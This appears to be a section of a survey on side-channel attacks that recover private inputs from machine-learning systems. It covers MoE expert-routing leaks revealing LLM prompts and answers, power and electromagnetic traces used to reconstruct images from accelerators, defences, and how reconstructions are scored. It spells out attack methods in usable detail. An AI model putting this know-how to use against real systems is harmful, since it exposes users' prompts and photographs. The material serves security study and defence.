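The measurements revealed less about the user's prompt than about the model's answer. The model processes a prompt's tokens together and groups them by expert, so the attacker learns only how many tokens each expert handled. It generates the answer one token at a time, which exposes the set of experts used for each token. Nuriyev and Kulp assume the attacker knows this set for every input token, so their results apply to an attacker whose machine helps run the model and can read the selections directly,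 but not to prompts observed through this side channel.

Ding and colleagues trained their decoders on selections recorded in software, then used them on both perfect records and real measurements.

| What they measured | Perfect record | Processor (CPU) | Graphics processor (GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true number of tokens per expert | 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Illness in the prompt identified | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
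| Active experts identified | 100% | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| Tokens of the answer recovered | 93.6% | 92.8% | 82.5% |

On the CPU, the real side channel gave almost the same token accuracy as a perfect record of the expert selections. On the GPU, misidentifying 5.7% of the experts lowered token accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Neighbouring experts share blocks of GPU memory, so an inactive expert between two active ones can look active. Nuriyev and Kulp's random noise does not include patterned errors like this.

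The near-perfect score for prompts comes from an easier task than reconstructing text. The attacker only had to pick one of 116 illnesses, and the prompts followed a fixed template that the attacker knew. With freely worded prompts, accuracy was 56.5% for short ones and 68.8% for long ones, even with a perfect record. Guessing would give about 0.9%. Scores on free text were below 10% for TinyMixtral, a model with only four experts per layer.

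Differences between the tasks may explain why Ding and colleagues recovered 93.6% of answer tokens with a simple decoder that handles one token at a time, while Nuriyev and Kulp's more complex decoder recovered 63.1%. DeepSeek's expert selections can carry up to 26 bits per layer, compared with 15 for gpt-oss-20b. Ding and colleagues also tested on answers from the same collection as their training data, which contained about 40,000 different tokens, while Nuriyev and Kulp used general web text and a vocabulary five times as large. When Ding and colleagues trained a decoder only on medical answers, its score on the same test fell to 67.8%. Training on three collections together raised the score to 92.6%.

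Many of the errors preserved the meaning, such as "home mouse" for "house mouse", but others changed it. In one answer about Nvidia, the year 1999 became 1989, and a reader could not tell from the reconstructed sentence that the year was wrong.

A classifier also used the token counts to identify people in photographs. Given a perfect record of the counts from a related model that accepts images, it identified which of 300 celebrities a photograph showed in 25.0% of cases, compared with 0.3% by guessing. The observer already had other photographs of each celebrity, so the classifier recognized people from a known list and did not reconstruct their faces.

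Most of these results come from a machine with little else to do. When other users ran the same model at the same time, their activity interfered with the measurements, and the attacker identified fewer of the active experts:

| Victim runs on | No other users | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 99.2% | 91.2% | 83.8% | 81.4% |
| GPU | 94.3% | 85.1% | 78.5% | 68.3% |

A fourth user made no further difference, because the hardware could run only three of these processes at once. Ding and colleagues do not report how much text they could recover under these conditions. With 94.3% of the experts, their simple decoder recovered 82.5% of the tokens on the quiet GPU, so it would probably do considerably worse with 68.3%. A decoder that uses context and trains on such measurements might make up part of the loss, but neither team tested one.

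## Measurements on hardware: from traces to images

Most attempts to reconstruct pictures from hardware traces target a network's first layer, where the chip multiplies the pixel values directly, so the observer has little or no network to invert. The hard part is reading thousands of numbers from a noisy current or voltage, matching each one to the right pixel, and converting it to a brightness.

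### Adding up the bits of a pixel

In *Practical Power Side-Channel Attack on Analog Compute-in-Memory Macro*, Wilhelmstätter, Stark and colleagues (2026) recorded the current on two of the supply lines of a chip that multiplies inside the memory holding the weights. The chip was running the first layer of VGG-16 on a greyscale MRI scan.

This chip processes numbers one bit at a time. For each position in the picture, it takes the surrounding 3 by 3 patch and handles the lowest bit of all nine pixels together, then the next bit, and so on up to the highest. Each position therefore produces eight short bursts of current, and a burst tends to be larger when more of the nine bits are 1s.

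To get a score for each burst, Wilhelmstätter and colleagues take its largest absolute value and rescale it so that the smallest burst in the trace scores 0 and the largest scores 1. The estimated brightness at position i is then

$$b_i = \sum_{j=0}^{7} 2^j\, \tilde{a}_{i,j}$$

where ã is the score for bit j. The highest bit counts 128 times as much as the lowest, as it does in the pixel itself.

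Suppose six pixels in a patch have brightness 200 (11001000 in binary) and three have brightness 40 (00101000). The table shows the brightness calculated from the true share of 1s in each burst, and then from invented scores that contain measurement errors.

| Weight of the bit | True share of 1s | Contribution | Score with errors | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6/9 | 85.3 | 0.60 | 76.8 |
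| 64 | 6/9 | 42.7 | 0.70 | 44.8 |
| 32 | 3/9 | 10.7 | 0.40 | 12.8 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 9/9 | 8.0 | 0.90 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Sum | | 146.7 | | 143.8 |

The true shares give 146.7, the average brightness of the nine pixels, so even perfect knowledge of the shares would produce a slightly blurred picture. Errors matter mainly in the top few bits. An error of 0.1 in the highest bit's score shifts the pixel by 13 levels, while the same error in the lowest bit's score shifts it by 0.1 of a level.

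With the true shares, the reconstructed scan had an SSIM of 0.92. With the measured traces, it was 0.71 on one supply line and 0.68 on the other. So the blur lowered the SSIM by 0.08, and the measurement lowered it by at least another 0.21. Some of that second drop may not be due to random noise, because the current also depends on the weights, which the method does not model.

The method uses no training pictures or learned prior, so none of the detail can come from other people's scans. The result is therefore unusually clean evidence about the leak, although it covers only one picture. The method also depends on the chip handling the bits in sequence. A chip that processed all eight bits at once would leak something closer to a Hamming weight, and the observer would not know which bits were 1s.

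### Silhouettes and templates

Wei, Luo and colleagues (2018) presented the first attack of this kind in *I Know What You See*. They used an oscilloscope to measure the power consumption of an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner can reconfigure. The FPGA ran a binarised network, whose weights are all −1 or 1, on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits.

An observer who passively records the chip's power draw can recover only a silhouette of the input image. The chip draws little power when the pixels entering the calculation match the previous ones, which happens mostly in the black background. Wei and colleagues counted how often each power level occurred, set a threshold where the count dropped most steeply, and marked everything below it as background. A separate classifier recognised 81.6% of 500 digits reconstructed this way.

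With filters of 5 by 5 pixels instead of 3 by 3, recognition fell to 64.6%. A single stroke pixel anywhere under the filter makes the whole patch look active, so larger filters produce thicker strokes. The classifier mistook many of these thickened digits for an 8.

An observer who can run pictures on the chip beforehand can also recover shades of grey. The power drawn in one clock cycle depends on a patch of 12 pixels, which has about 8 × 10²⁸ possible combinations, too many to try. Wei and colleagues ran 300 digits and built a table, which they call a power template, of each patch that occurred and the power the chip drew when processing it with nine different filters. To attack a new digit, they looked up the patches with similar power readings, which left around 1,600 candidates per cycle on average. Neighbouring patches overlap, so they chose candidates that matched on the shared pixels.

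The classifier recognised 89.8% of 200 digits reconstructed from the template. When Wei and colleagues skipped the last step and averaged the candidates instead, it recognised only 15%, but the average pixel error barely differed, at 3.0 brightness levels with averaging and 1.7 without. The averaged images had errors at a few critical points, especially the edges of strokes, and errors at so few points hardly affect an average over the whole image.

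The template consists of patches from other digits, so it also acts as a prior. Wei and colleagues applied it to one mammogram, a very different kind of picture. The reconstructed image showed the outline of the breast and its gradual brightening towards the centre, but not every detail.

In *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs* (2021), Moini, Tian and colleagues measured voltage without an oscilloscope. They built a sensor from the FPGA's own circuits, next to a binarised network that classified MNIST digits. In each clock cycle, the sensor records how far a signal travels along a chain of logic elements. The signal travels less far when the voltage drops.

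Their reconstruction is again a silhouette. They averaged thousands of runs on the same digit, filtered out slow drifts in voltage, separated strokes from background with a threshold, and smoothed the result by reducing its total variation. On two laboratory boards, the correlation between the original and the reconstruction was 0.79 and 0.74 after 3,000 runs. On an FPGA rented from Amazon, it was 0.72 after 6,000 runs. When they moved the sensor away from the network to another part of the chip, the correlation fell to between 0.55 and 0.70.

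The black background contributed a lot to this result. Changing its brightness from 0 to 1, which no viewer would notice, lowered the correlation on one board from 0.82 to 0.62. With pictures of clothes, the outlines were recognisable, but the fabric's texture was missing.

Moini and colleagues also tested whether the repeated inputs must be identical. They made 6,000 noisy copies of one digit by flipping the lowest bit of randomly chosen pixels, and ran each copy once. The correlation on the same board stayed at 0.75 or higher unless they flipped the bit in every pixel, which changed the whole background from 0 to 1. Small camera noise would therefore not stop an observer from averaging, although real video frames can differ by much more.

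### Correlation with known weights

If the observer knows the weights, one run can be enough to recover the input. In a fully connected layer, the chip multiplies each input value by many weights in turn, and each multiplication produces its own segment of the trace. In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) separated these segments. For every possible input value, they calculated the Hamming weights of the products, then kept the value whose predictions correlated best with the measurements.

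In the following example, the chip multiplies an unknown whole number by the known weights 1, 3, 5 and 7. The sensor readings are 2.1, 3.8, 3.2 and 2.9.

| Candidate | Products | Hamming weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 9, 15, 21 | 2, 2, 4, 3 |
| 5 | 5, 15, 25, 35 | 2, 4, 3, 3 |
| 9 | 9, 27, 45, 63 | 2, 4, 4, 6 |

The first product has the same Hamming weight for all three candidates, but together the four readings point clearly to 5. Known multipliers remove the ambiguity of a single Hamming weight because each one scrambles the bits differently. The readings still can't distinguish 5 from 10, because doubling a number only shifts its binary digits and leaves the Hamming weight unchanged. The chip that Batina and colleagues attacked stores a number's scale in separate bits, which they also recovered from the trace.

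Their attack needed at least 20 multiplications to recover an input reliably, so they consider it suitable for networks with at least 40 units in the first hidden layer. They measured the electromagnetic field of a simple microcontroller after opening its package. The 2018 experiment recovered individual numbers, not images. Recovering an image would require repeating the calculation for every pixel, and a few badly estimated pixels would appear as isolated specks that a simple smoothness prior could remove. A later poster, *Recovering the input of neural networks via single shot side-channel attacks* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019), presents recovery from a single measurement as a threat in its own right.

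Randomly reordering the multiplications on each run would disrupt this attack, because the observer could no longer tell which weight belongs to which piece of the trace. Batina and colleagues suggest this defence, along with mixing random numbers into the calculation, but both slow the computation and require more chip area.

### Learned decoders for traces

Templates and correlation require a model of how the signal arises. A learned decoder uses training pairs instead, which helps when a trace is long and only a small part of it depends on the image.

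*Private Image Reconstruction from System Side Channels Using Generative Models* (Yuan, Wang and Zhang, 2021) presents the first attack to use generative models on side-channel traces. It targets the software that decodes a JPEG or PNG file before a neural network can process the picture, rather than the network itself. Decoding one file produces 700,000 to 1.3 million memory accesses, and their pattern depends partly on the image.

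Yuan and colleagues tested three versions of this signal. One lists which 64-byte block of memory each access touched, another lists only the 4,096-byte page, and the last records a single bit for each access, to show whether it was a read or a write. Their method has three stages:

1. Fold the long trace into a stack of square grids, so that neighbouring records stay close together and a convolutional network can process them.
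2. Convert the grids into a coarse picture with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a short code and expands it again. During training, it processes both the traces and the original pictures, and a penalty pushes the two codes for the same picture towards each other.
3. Sharpen the coarse picture with a GAN.

Even the one-bit signal gave pictures that resembled the originals, and Yuan and colleagues report that they could match a reconstruction, such as a face, to the right original among many candidates. But the GAN's training formula rewards only looking like a real photograph and staying close to the coarse picture. It never compares the output with the private original. The GAN therefore adds plausible fine detail in the last stage, while the evidence from the trace is in the coarse picture.

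They recorded the memory accesses with a software tool that intercepts them, so the experiment resembles those with clean features. An observer spying on a processor's cache would miss some accesses and record others wrongly.

Similar decoders soon followed for power traces. According to Etim and colleagues, *Power2Picture* (2023) used a generative convolutional network to recover MNIST digits and small greyscale pictures of clothes from the readings of a voltage sensor on an FPGA. *PowerGAN*, also from 2023, reconstructed brain scans from simulated traces. Wilhelmstätter and colleagues note that the researchers could control every imperfection in such a simulation, so it is weaker evidence than a measurement on a manufactured chip.

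In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues attacked Google's Coral Edge TPU, a commercial chip that runs neural networks in small devices. They recorded its electromagnetic field while it processed known pictures, and trained a generative network with a specially designed loss. They then reconstructed pictures that the chip had processed with different network architectures. The result matters because they could not design the chip's circuits to suit the attack, as researchers can on an FPGA.

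A decoder trained on one hardware design may be useless on another. Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks*, tried only to identify which of ten categories a CIFAR-10 photograph belonged to. Their classifier was correct for 43.8% of electromagnetic traces, compared with 10% for guessing. They then built the same network from different kinds of circuit on the same FPGA. A classifier trained on one version was correct about 10% of the time on the others, and 15% at best. The network's weights were identical in all versions, so an attacker who knows the network still needs a copy of the hardware design.

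How much the chip did at once also affected accuracy. When Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues spread the calculation over more clock cycles, with fewer circuits active at a time, accuracy fell from 50.2% to 26.6%, and speed dropped from 3,144 pictures per second to 241. On the in-memory chip, however, the observer could tell the bits apart because the chip processed them in sequence. Sequential processing gives an observer more separate readings but makes each one weaker, and which effect matters more probably depends on the sensor.

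### Colour photographs from a shared chip

Etim and colleagues used a voltage sensor on an FPGA to attack photographs instead of digits. The victim ran a single filter from VGG's first layer. The filter has 222 by 222 positions in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, and the sensor took about 42 samples at each position. The sensor's memory could hold the samples for only half a picture, so the victim processed every picture twice and the researchers joined the halves.

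Etim and colleagues interpreted the traces in two ways, which lead to different attacks. If power follows brightness, an attacker can turn the readings directly into a picture. If power follows the Hamming weight, which they consider physically realistic, the attacker gets a grid of numbers from 0 to 8. This grid looks little like the photograph but may still be enough to identify the object in it.

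The first tests of the brightness attack used simple patterns. The sensor reproduced an image split into black and white halves very well, but finer checkerboards had clear errors, and smooth gradients turned into a few bands of grey. It could therefore distinguish black from white much better than it could distinguish similar greys.

They then reconstructed five photographs and enlarged the results to the original sizes, which ranged from 500 by 409 pixels to several times that in each direction. Enlarging lowers the scores even without measurement error, because the smaller image lacks some of the original's detail. To measure this effect, Etim and colleagues shrank the originals to 222 by 222 pixels and enlarged them again. No attack at this resolution could be expected to score higher. The table gives averages over the five photographs.

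| Picture compared with the original | PSNR (decibels) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Original, shrunk and enlarged | 28.25 | 0.781 |
| Greyscale picture from a combined trace | 14.25 | 0.417 |
| The same picture, recoloured | 14.21 | 0.417 |
| Colour picture from separate traces for red, green and blue | 14.77 | 0.426 |
| All six versions of the attack | 14.40 | 0.420 |

The six versions differ in whether the observer has separate colour traces and in how they enlarge and recolour the picture. Resizing alone lowers SSIM by 0.219, and the six versions lower it by a further 0.361 on average. Most of the loss therefore comes from the measurement and the recolouring. A PSNR of 14.40 corresponds to a typical error of about 49 brightness levels, compared with 10 for resizing alone.

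Etim and colleagues used existing software to add plausible colours to the greyscale pictures reconstructed from combined traces. To test whether this brought the pictures closer to the originals, they compared both versions with the colour originals, copying the grey values into all three colour channels for the greyscale version. Scoring the greyscale version against a greyscale original would have avoided any penalty for missing colour.

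On average, recolouring lowered PSNR by 0.04 decibels and left SSIM unchanged to three decimal places. It raised one photograph's PSNR by 0.9 decibels and lowered another's by 1.0. Etim and colleagues conclude that the colours are essentially invented, and they expect better results from software trained on similar pictures. Even then, the colours would come from the training pictures and not from the trace, just as Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder took its colours for sky and grass from its training pictures.

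Separate traces for the three colours contain real colour information. Etim and colleagues call them the most important factor for a faithful picture and describe the results as much sharper, but the PSNR scores only partly support this. They rose by up to about 2 decibels for the three more colourful photographs and fell for the other two, for an average gain of about half a decibel.

The Hamming-weight attack aims to identify the object in a picture. Etim and colleagues converted ImageNet photographs into grids of Hamming weights, multiplied by 31 to fill the usual brightness range, and trained five kinds of classifier on them. Given exact Hamming weights calculated in software, the classifiers assigned between 58.6% and 74.2% of 50,000 new photographs to the correct category out of 1,000. An observer who could measure Hamming weights perfectly would therefore usually learn what a picture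 shows.

Real traces gave much poorer results. Etim and colleagues measured nine photographs, six with high contrast and three with very low contrast. Every classifier failed on all the low-contrast photographs, and the measured grids clearly did not match the true ones. At least one of seven trained classifiers was right for each high-contrast photograph, but this count is generous because a real observer would not know which classifier to believe. The best single classifier was right for four of the nine photographs, and the one with the highest accuracy in software was right for two.

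Another reason for caution is that Etim and colleagues amplified the signal by making the victim draw extra power according to the Hamming weight of each pixel, which is the quantity they wanted to measure. They argue that this only magnifies an existing leak, and that more measurements or a better sensor could replace the amplification. That is plausible, but the experiment does not show how many measurements an unmodified circuit would require.

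### Substituting pixels as a defence

Etim and colleagues propose a defence that uses a fixed table to change the photograph before the chip processes it. The table replaces each brightness with one that has a different Hamming weight and is at most 30, 60 or 90 levels away. For example, with a limit of 30, brightness 100 becomes 130, and its Hamming weight goes from 3 to 2.

The example also shows why the defence does badly. The defence changes the attacker's signal by one step out of eight, but shifts the brightness values given to the victim's own network by 30 levels. The table compares the damage to both sides, using 50,000 photographs and exact Hamming weights. Figures are the percentage of photographs classified correctly.

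| Network | Victim, no defence | Victim, limit 30 | Victim, limit 90 | Attacker, no defence | Attacker, limit 90 | Attacker, limit 90, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 72.4 | 28.5 | 2.4 | 63.6 | 52.9 | 54.7 |
| Vision transformer | 79.7 | 67.6 | 23.5 | 59.3 | 45.5 | 56.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 84.1 | 73.2 | 49.8 | 74.2 | 66.6 | 71.5 |

At the highest limit, for each of these types of network, the attacker's retrained network identified the photographs more often than the victim's. Retraining the victim's network on changed photographs might narrow this gap, but Etim and colleagues retrained only the attacker's.

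The defence appeared more effective on the measured traces than on the 50,000 photographs. On traces from the six high-contrast photographs, the seven classifiers made 16 correct identifications in 42 attempts without the defence, but only 6 with a limit of 30. On the 50,000 photographs, the same limit reduced the accuracy of the attacker's VGG-19 classifier only from 63.6% to 60.6%. Six photographs may be too few for a reliable comparison, or the defence may do more harm to a signal that already contains measurement errors.

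A better table could change the Hamming weight a lot and the brightness very little, for instance by replacing 128 with 127. Etim and colleagues calculate that, with a limit of 30, such a table would change the Hamming weight by 3.5 steps on average and the brightness by 15.6 levels. They have not tested it, and an attacker could retrain on pictures altered with this table too.

### How measured traces differ from clean features

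The table compares the power and voltage measurements that produced pictures.

| Study | Target and signal | Image size | Test inputs | Prior | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, silhouettes | Binarised network on an FPGA, oscilloscope | 28 × 28 | 500 digits | Plain background | 81.6% recognised |
| Wei and colleagues, templates | The same, with nine filters | 28 × 28 | 200 digits | Patches from 300 other digits | 89.8% recognised |
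| Moini and colleagues | Binarised network on an FPGA, on-chip sensor | 28 × 28 | 10 digits, with scores for one | Plain background, smoothness | Correlation 0.72–0.79 |
| Wilhelmstätter and colleagues | In-memory chip, supply current | Not given | 1 scan | None | SSIM 0.71 |
| Etim and colleagues, brightness | One filter on an FPGA, on-chip sensor | 222 × 222, then enlarged | 5 photographs | Colouring software in some versions | SSIM 0.420 |
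| Etim and colleagues, Hamming weights | The same | 222 × 222 | 9 photographs | Classifiers trained on ImageNet | Best classifier right for 4 |

With clean features from the first layer, He and colleagues reconstructed small photographs with an SSIM above 0.99. The hardware attacks also target the first layer, but reached only 0.42 and 0.71. The comparison is rough because the pictures and their sizes differ, but it suggests that measurement is the main obstacle at this depth. None of the studies in the table inverts a deeper layer, so they don't show whether an observer could measure a mask or deep features well enough to use the decoders that work on clean ones.

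Most of the test pictures were easy to reconstruct. A digit is nearly black and white, so an observer who can distinguish only two levels still recovers most of it. The failures with low-contrast photographs, smooth gradients and the texture of clothes all occurred where the observer needed finer distinctions.

These results may understate the danger because none of the attacks in the table uses a generative prior as strong as a diffusion model, which could turn a noisy reconstruction into a convincing photograph. With an error of 49 brightness levels, however, the prior would have to supply much of the detail.

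Several conditions favoured the attackers. Etim and colleagues slowed the victim circuit to 25 MHz, so their sensor took two readings per clock cycle. Real accelerators on cloud FPGAs run at 100 to 300 MHz, where the same sensor would take one reading every two to six cycles and mix up neighbouring pixels. Faster sensors exist, and Moini and colleagues succeeded at 100 to 120 MHz, but they used thousands of repeated runs and very simple pictures. In both experiments, the attacker also knew when the calculation started and how the circuit worked through the picture. Etim and colleagues also left out the rest of the network and any other circuits, whose power consumption would have added noise.

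None of these reconstructions comes from a system in ordinary use. The researchers ran the target networks themselves and chose the images. In the test on Amazon's cloud, Moini and colleagues controlled both the network and the sensor. Amazon gives each FPGA to only one customer at a time, so an attacker can't currently place a sensor next to another customer's network there. Small devices such as the Edge TPU are a more immediate concern, because an attacker who gets hold of one can measure it directly.

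## Studies of the scores: likeness, recognition and invented detail

PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS measure how similar two images are. A person whose photograph leaks is more likely to care whether a stranger could recognise them in the reconstruction. Researchers have tested how well these scores predict recognition, and how much of the detail in a convincing reconstruction comes from the activations.

### Agreement with people

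Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, attacked 14 image classifiers on each of five image datasets and had five annotators judge each sampled reconstruction. For everyday objects, annotators chose a category from a short list or answered "none". For faces and dog breeds, they saw an original image next to the reconstruction and decided whether both showed the same person or breed. Some pairs were deliberately mismatched.

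Sun and colleagues then ranked the 14 classifiers by how many reconstructions people recognised, and again by each score. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Fourteen classifiers form 91 pairs. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the PSNR ranking matched the human ranking on 67 pairs and reversed it on 24, so τ is 0.47. τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table leaves out minus signs, which only mean that a lower score indicates a closer likeness.

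| Collection | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | SemSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Imagenette | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| CelebA faces | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.59 |

SemSim is a network that Sun and colleagues trained on the annotators' answers for the other four collections. It agreed with people best every time. The order of the three older scores is less certain, because random rankings of 14 classifiers give τ values with a standard deviation of about 0.2. An ordinary classifier can also substitute for human annotators if it is accurate enough. On CIFAR-100, one with 82% accuracy reached a τ of 0.70, and one with 65% accuracy reached 0.50.

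These attacks used gradients, the weight adjustments a network calculates during training, so their reconstructions may have different flaws from those made from activations. The study's findings are also more useful for comparing classifiers than for judging a single picture.

The scores can also rank the same results in opposite orders. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks that recover training data, tested one attack on classifiers trained on 500 and 1,000 pictures. SSIM was higher with 1,000 pictures (0.120 against 0.035), but PSNR was lower (8.6 decibels against 9.4).

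### Good scores for anonymous faces

PSNR can rate an unrecognisable face above a recognisable one. Suppose the eyes, nose and mouth fill a tenth of a portrait. A blurred reconstruction that is wrong by 30 brightness levels there and by 3 everywhere else has a good PSNR of 28.2 decibels, but the face could be almost anyone's. A reconstruction that shows every feature sharply but is 40 levels too bright throughout has a PSNR of only 16.1 decibels, though a friend would recognise the person at once. The extra brightness has little effect on SSIM, but shifting a sharp face a few pixels to the left lowers the score.

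*LBFTI* (2026), which reconstructs faces from the data that recognition systems store, cites psychological findings that people recognise faces mainly by inner features and less by hair or outline. A score for the whole picture therefore depends mostly on areas that matter little for identity. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, warns that a high SSIM may largely reflect the background.

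Some researchers now score the reconstruction without its background. *LightSplit* (2026) adds scores for the foreground alone when pictures are mostly black, and *PrivHAR-Bench* (2026), a collection of test videos, calculates SSIM only inside a box around the person. This helps, but the overbright portrait would still get a low PSNR. Whole-picture scores also remain in use, for example in *FedPix* (2026), which measures leakage with PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS.

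*Conditional Imaging for Privacy-Preserving Visual Sensing* (2026) uses a separate, more direct test of identity. It runs a face recognition program, but only on the unauthorised reconstructions in which the program can find a face. This leaves out the worst failures, so the resulting estimate favours the attacker.

### When recognition programs are wrong

Recognition programs can accept a picture as a likeness of someone when no person would. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) examined attacks that recover a person's face from a classifier trained on photographs of them. These attacks adjust a picture until the classifier labels it as that person. Researchers usually check the result with a second classifier trained on the same photographs.

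Ho and colleagues instead used Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose AI model, to compare each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target. In a test on real photographs, Gemini accepted 93.8% of matches and 4.4% of mismatches. In one typical attack, the second classifier accepted 91.4% of the reconstructions and Gemini accepted 28.4%. The classifier accepted 94.6% of the reconstructions that Gemini accepted and 90.1% of those that Gemini rejected, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two groups. It misclassified fewer than 1% of ordinary photographs of strangers as the target, so general leniency doesn't explain the result.

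The likely cause is that the search finds patterns that similar classifiers respond to and people don't. Reconstructing a picture by matching activations and then scoring it with a similar network could have the same problem. It is probably milder there, since thousands of activations constrain a picture much more than one class label does.

*DiffMI* (2025) reduces this risk by testing reconstructed faces with several recognition models and against other photographs of the same person. In *Forbes* (2024), a study of disguised faces, 15 volunteers each tried to pick the right person from five candidates, using a photograph with a different pose and background, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

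Standard tests can also understate a leak. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* reports that simple changes to the attack raised the leakage of training faces to between 1.16 and 6.59 times the usual figure. Different classifiers also identified different shares of people from the same reconstructions.

### The observed part and the invented part

Suppose a sensor measures only the sum of two pixels, and the true picture is (150, 50), so the reading is 200. Raising one pixel and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the reading unchanged. Changes that a linear measurement cannot register form its null space. Any picture x is the sum of a part that the reading determines and a part in the null space:

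$$x = H^{+}Hx + (x - H^{+}Hx)$$

H is the measurement and H⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which here divides the reading equally between the two pixels. The true picture is (100, 100) + (50, −50), and the observer has to get the (50, −50) from a prior.

An observer who expects the right pixel to be brighter might reconstruct (60, 140). This fits the reading perfectly, but both pixels are wrong by 90. The reconstruction's null part is (−40, 40) instead of (50, −50). In *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020) call the difference, (−90, 90), a hallucination map. Calculating this map requires the original picture, so researchers can use it to test a method, but an observer can't use it to check a reconstruction.

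Their definition also covers changes whose effect on the measurement is too small to distinguish from noise, such as changes to the second pixel in the earlier 3.001 example.

Bhadra and colleagues simulated an MRI scanner that records a third of the usual data. They compared three reconstruction methods: total variation, the deep image prior, and a decoder trained on 2,500 adult brain scans. The table gives the median SSIM in the regions where the maps showed invented structure.

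| Test scans | Trained decoder | Total variation | Deep image prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Children with epilepsy | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The decoder lost its advantage on the children's scans and added false structures that the other two methods did not. Those scans also came from different machines, so age may not be the only reason.

A neural network isn't linear, so the input changes that leave its activations the same vary from picture to picture. In the earlier layer with units for x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂, a small change in x₁ affects the activations at (3, 1) but not at (−1, 1). A sum of power readings is closer to the two-pixel case. A colour change that keeps the total of red, green and blue constant would be roughly invisible in Etim and colleagues' combined traces.

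### Spurious reconstruction

In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024), Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues tested methods that use brain scans to reconstruct what a person is looking at. Brain scans differ from leaked activations, but the reconstruction methods are similar. A trained translator converts the scan into image features, and a diffusion model turns these into a picture.

The results looked impressive on the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of scans. But its photographs fall into only about 40 groups, such as giraffes and tennis, and many test photographs closely resemble training ones. On a collection with separate training and test categories, the same methods produced realistic pictures that matched the originals much less well. The pictures were realistic even when the person had seen a simple geometric shape.

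A linear translator can only output weighted sums of the features in its training data:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i m_i\,y_i$$

Here yᵢ are the features of the training pictures, and the scan affects only the weights mᵢ. If the training pictures show only giraffes and tennis, every scan produces some mixture of giraffe and tennis features. The generator can turn even a meaningless mixture into a convincing picture.

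One of the original studies generated five pictures per scan and showed the one most similar to the true photograph. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the scan data to remove any information about the photograph, made the same selection, and still found convincing examples. If a generator produces 40 kinds of picture equally often, one attempt has a 2.5% chance of being the right kind, and five attempts have about a 12% chance of including at least one that is. That would give about 120 good examples for every 1,000 photographs.

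A common score can hide this failure. It is the share of comparisons in which the reconstruction is closer to the true photograph than to one other photograph. Suppose a method always gets the category right but nothing else, and there are k equally common categories. Its expected score is

$$\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

because it has to guess only when both photographs are from the same category. This gives 75% for two categories and 98.8% for 40. In a harder test, Shirakawa and colleagues compared the translated CLIP features with those of 8,860 photographs, and the right one was almost never the closest. Features from the middle layers of VGG-19 did moderately well in the same test, so the scans contained more detail than the failed methods had recovered.

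### Checks and the errors they catch

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, judge a test by its likelihood ratio, the chance that a genuine reconstruction passes divided by the chance that a spurious one does. In their illustration, 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic, so the ratio for that test is 1.06. If the test is instead to identify the original among 100 candidates, 90% of genuine reconstructions pass but only 1% of spurious ones, so the ratio is 90. An analyst who starts from even odds could be 51% confident that a reconstruction is genuine if it passes the first test, or 99% confident if it passes the second.

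| Check | What the researcher does | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | Submits an average picture, or runs the generator without the leak | Credit for a score that needs no leak |
| Shuffled signal | Pairs each picture with another picture's signal | Convincing results that don't depend on the leak |
| New people or classes | Leaves them out of the training data | Recall of familiar examples |
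| Several samples | Generates several pictures from one signal and shows them all | Invented details that change each time; selection of lucky results |
| Many candidates | Looks for the original among many similar pictures | Success based only on category or background |

The baseline without a signal has to suit the method. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) divides the typical error by the error of the best guess without a leak, so a ratio of 1 means the leak didn't help. For the earlier pixel with a standard deviation of 40, the best estimate has a ratio of 0.24 when the noise is 10 and 0.95 when it is 120. An ideal generative method outputs a random plausible value instead, and its ratio at the higher noise level is 1.34. The leak still helped, because the same generator would have a ratio of 1.41 without any signal.

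Shuffling signals is a stricter test when they are swapped only within a category. If the signal contains more than the category, a reconstruction of a giraffe picture should match the original less well when it is made from another giraffe picture's signal. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, propose a within-category control for reconstructing imagined pictures. They also assessed ten brain-imaging studies against a ten-item reporting checklist, and none reported every item in a form that others could fully check.

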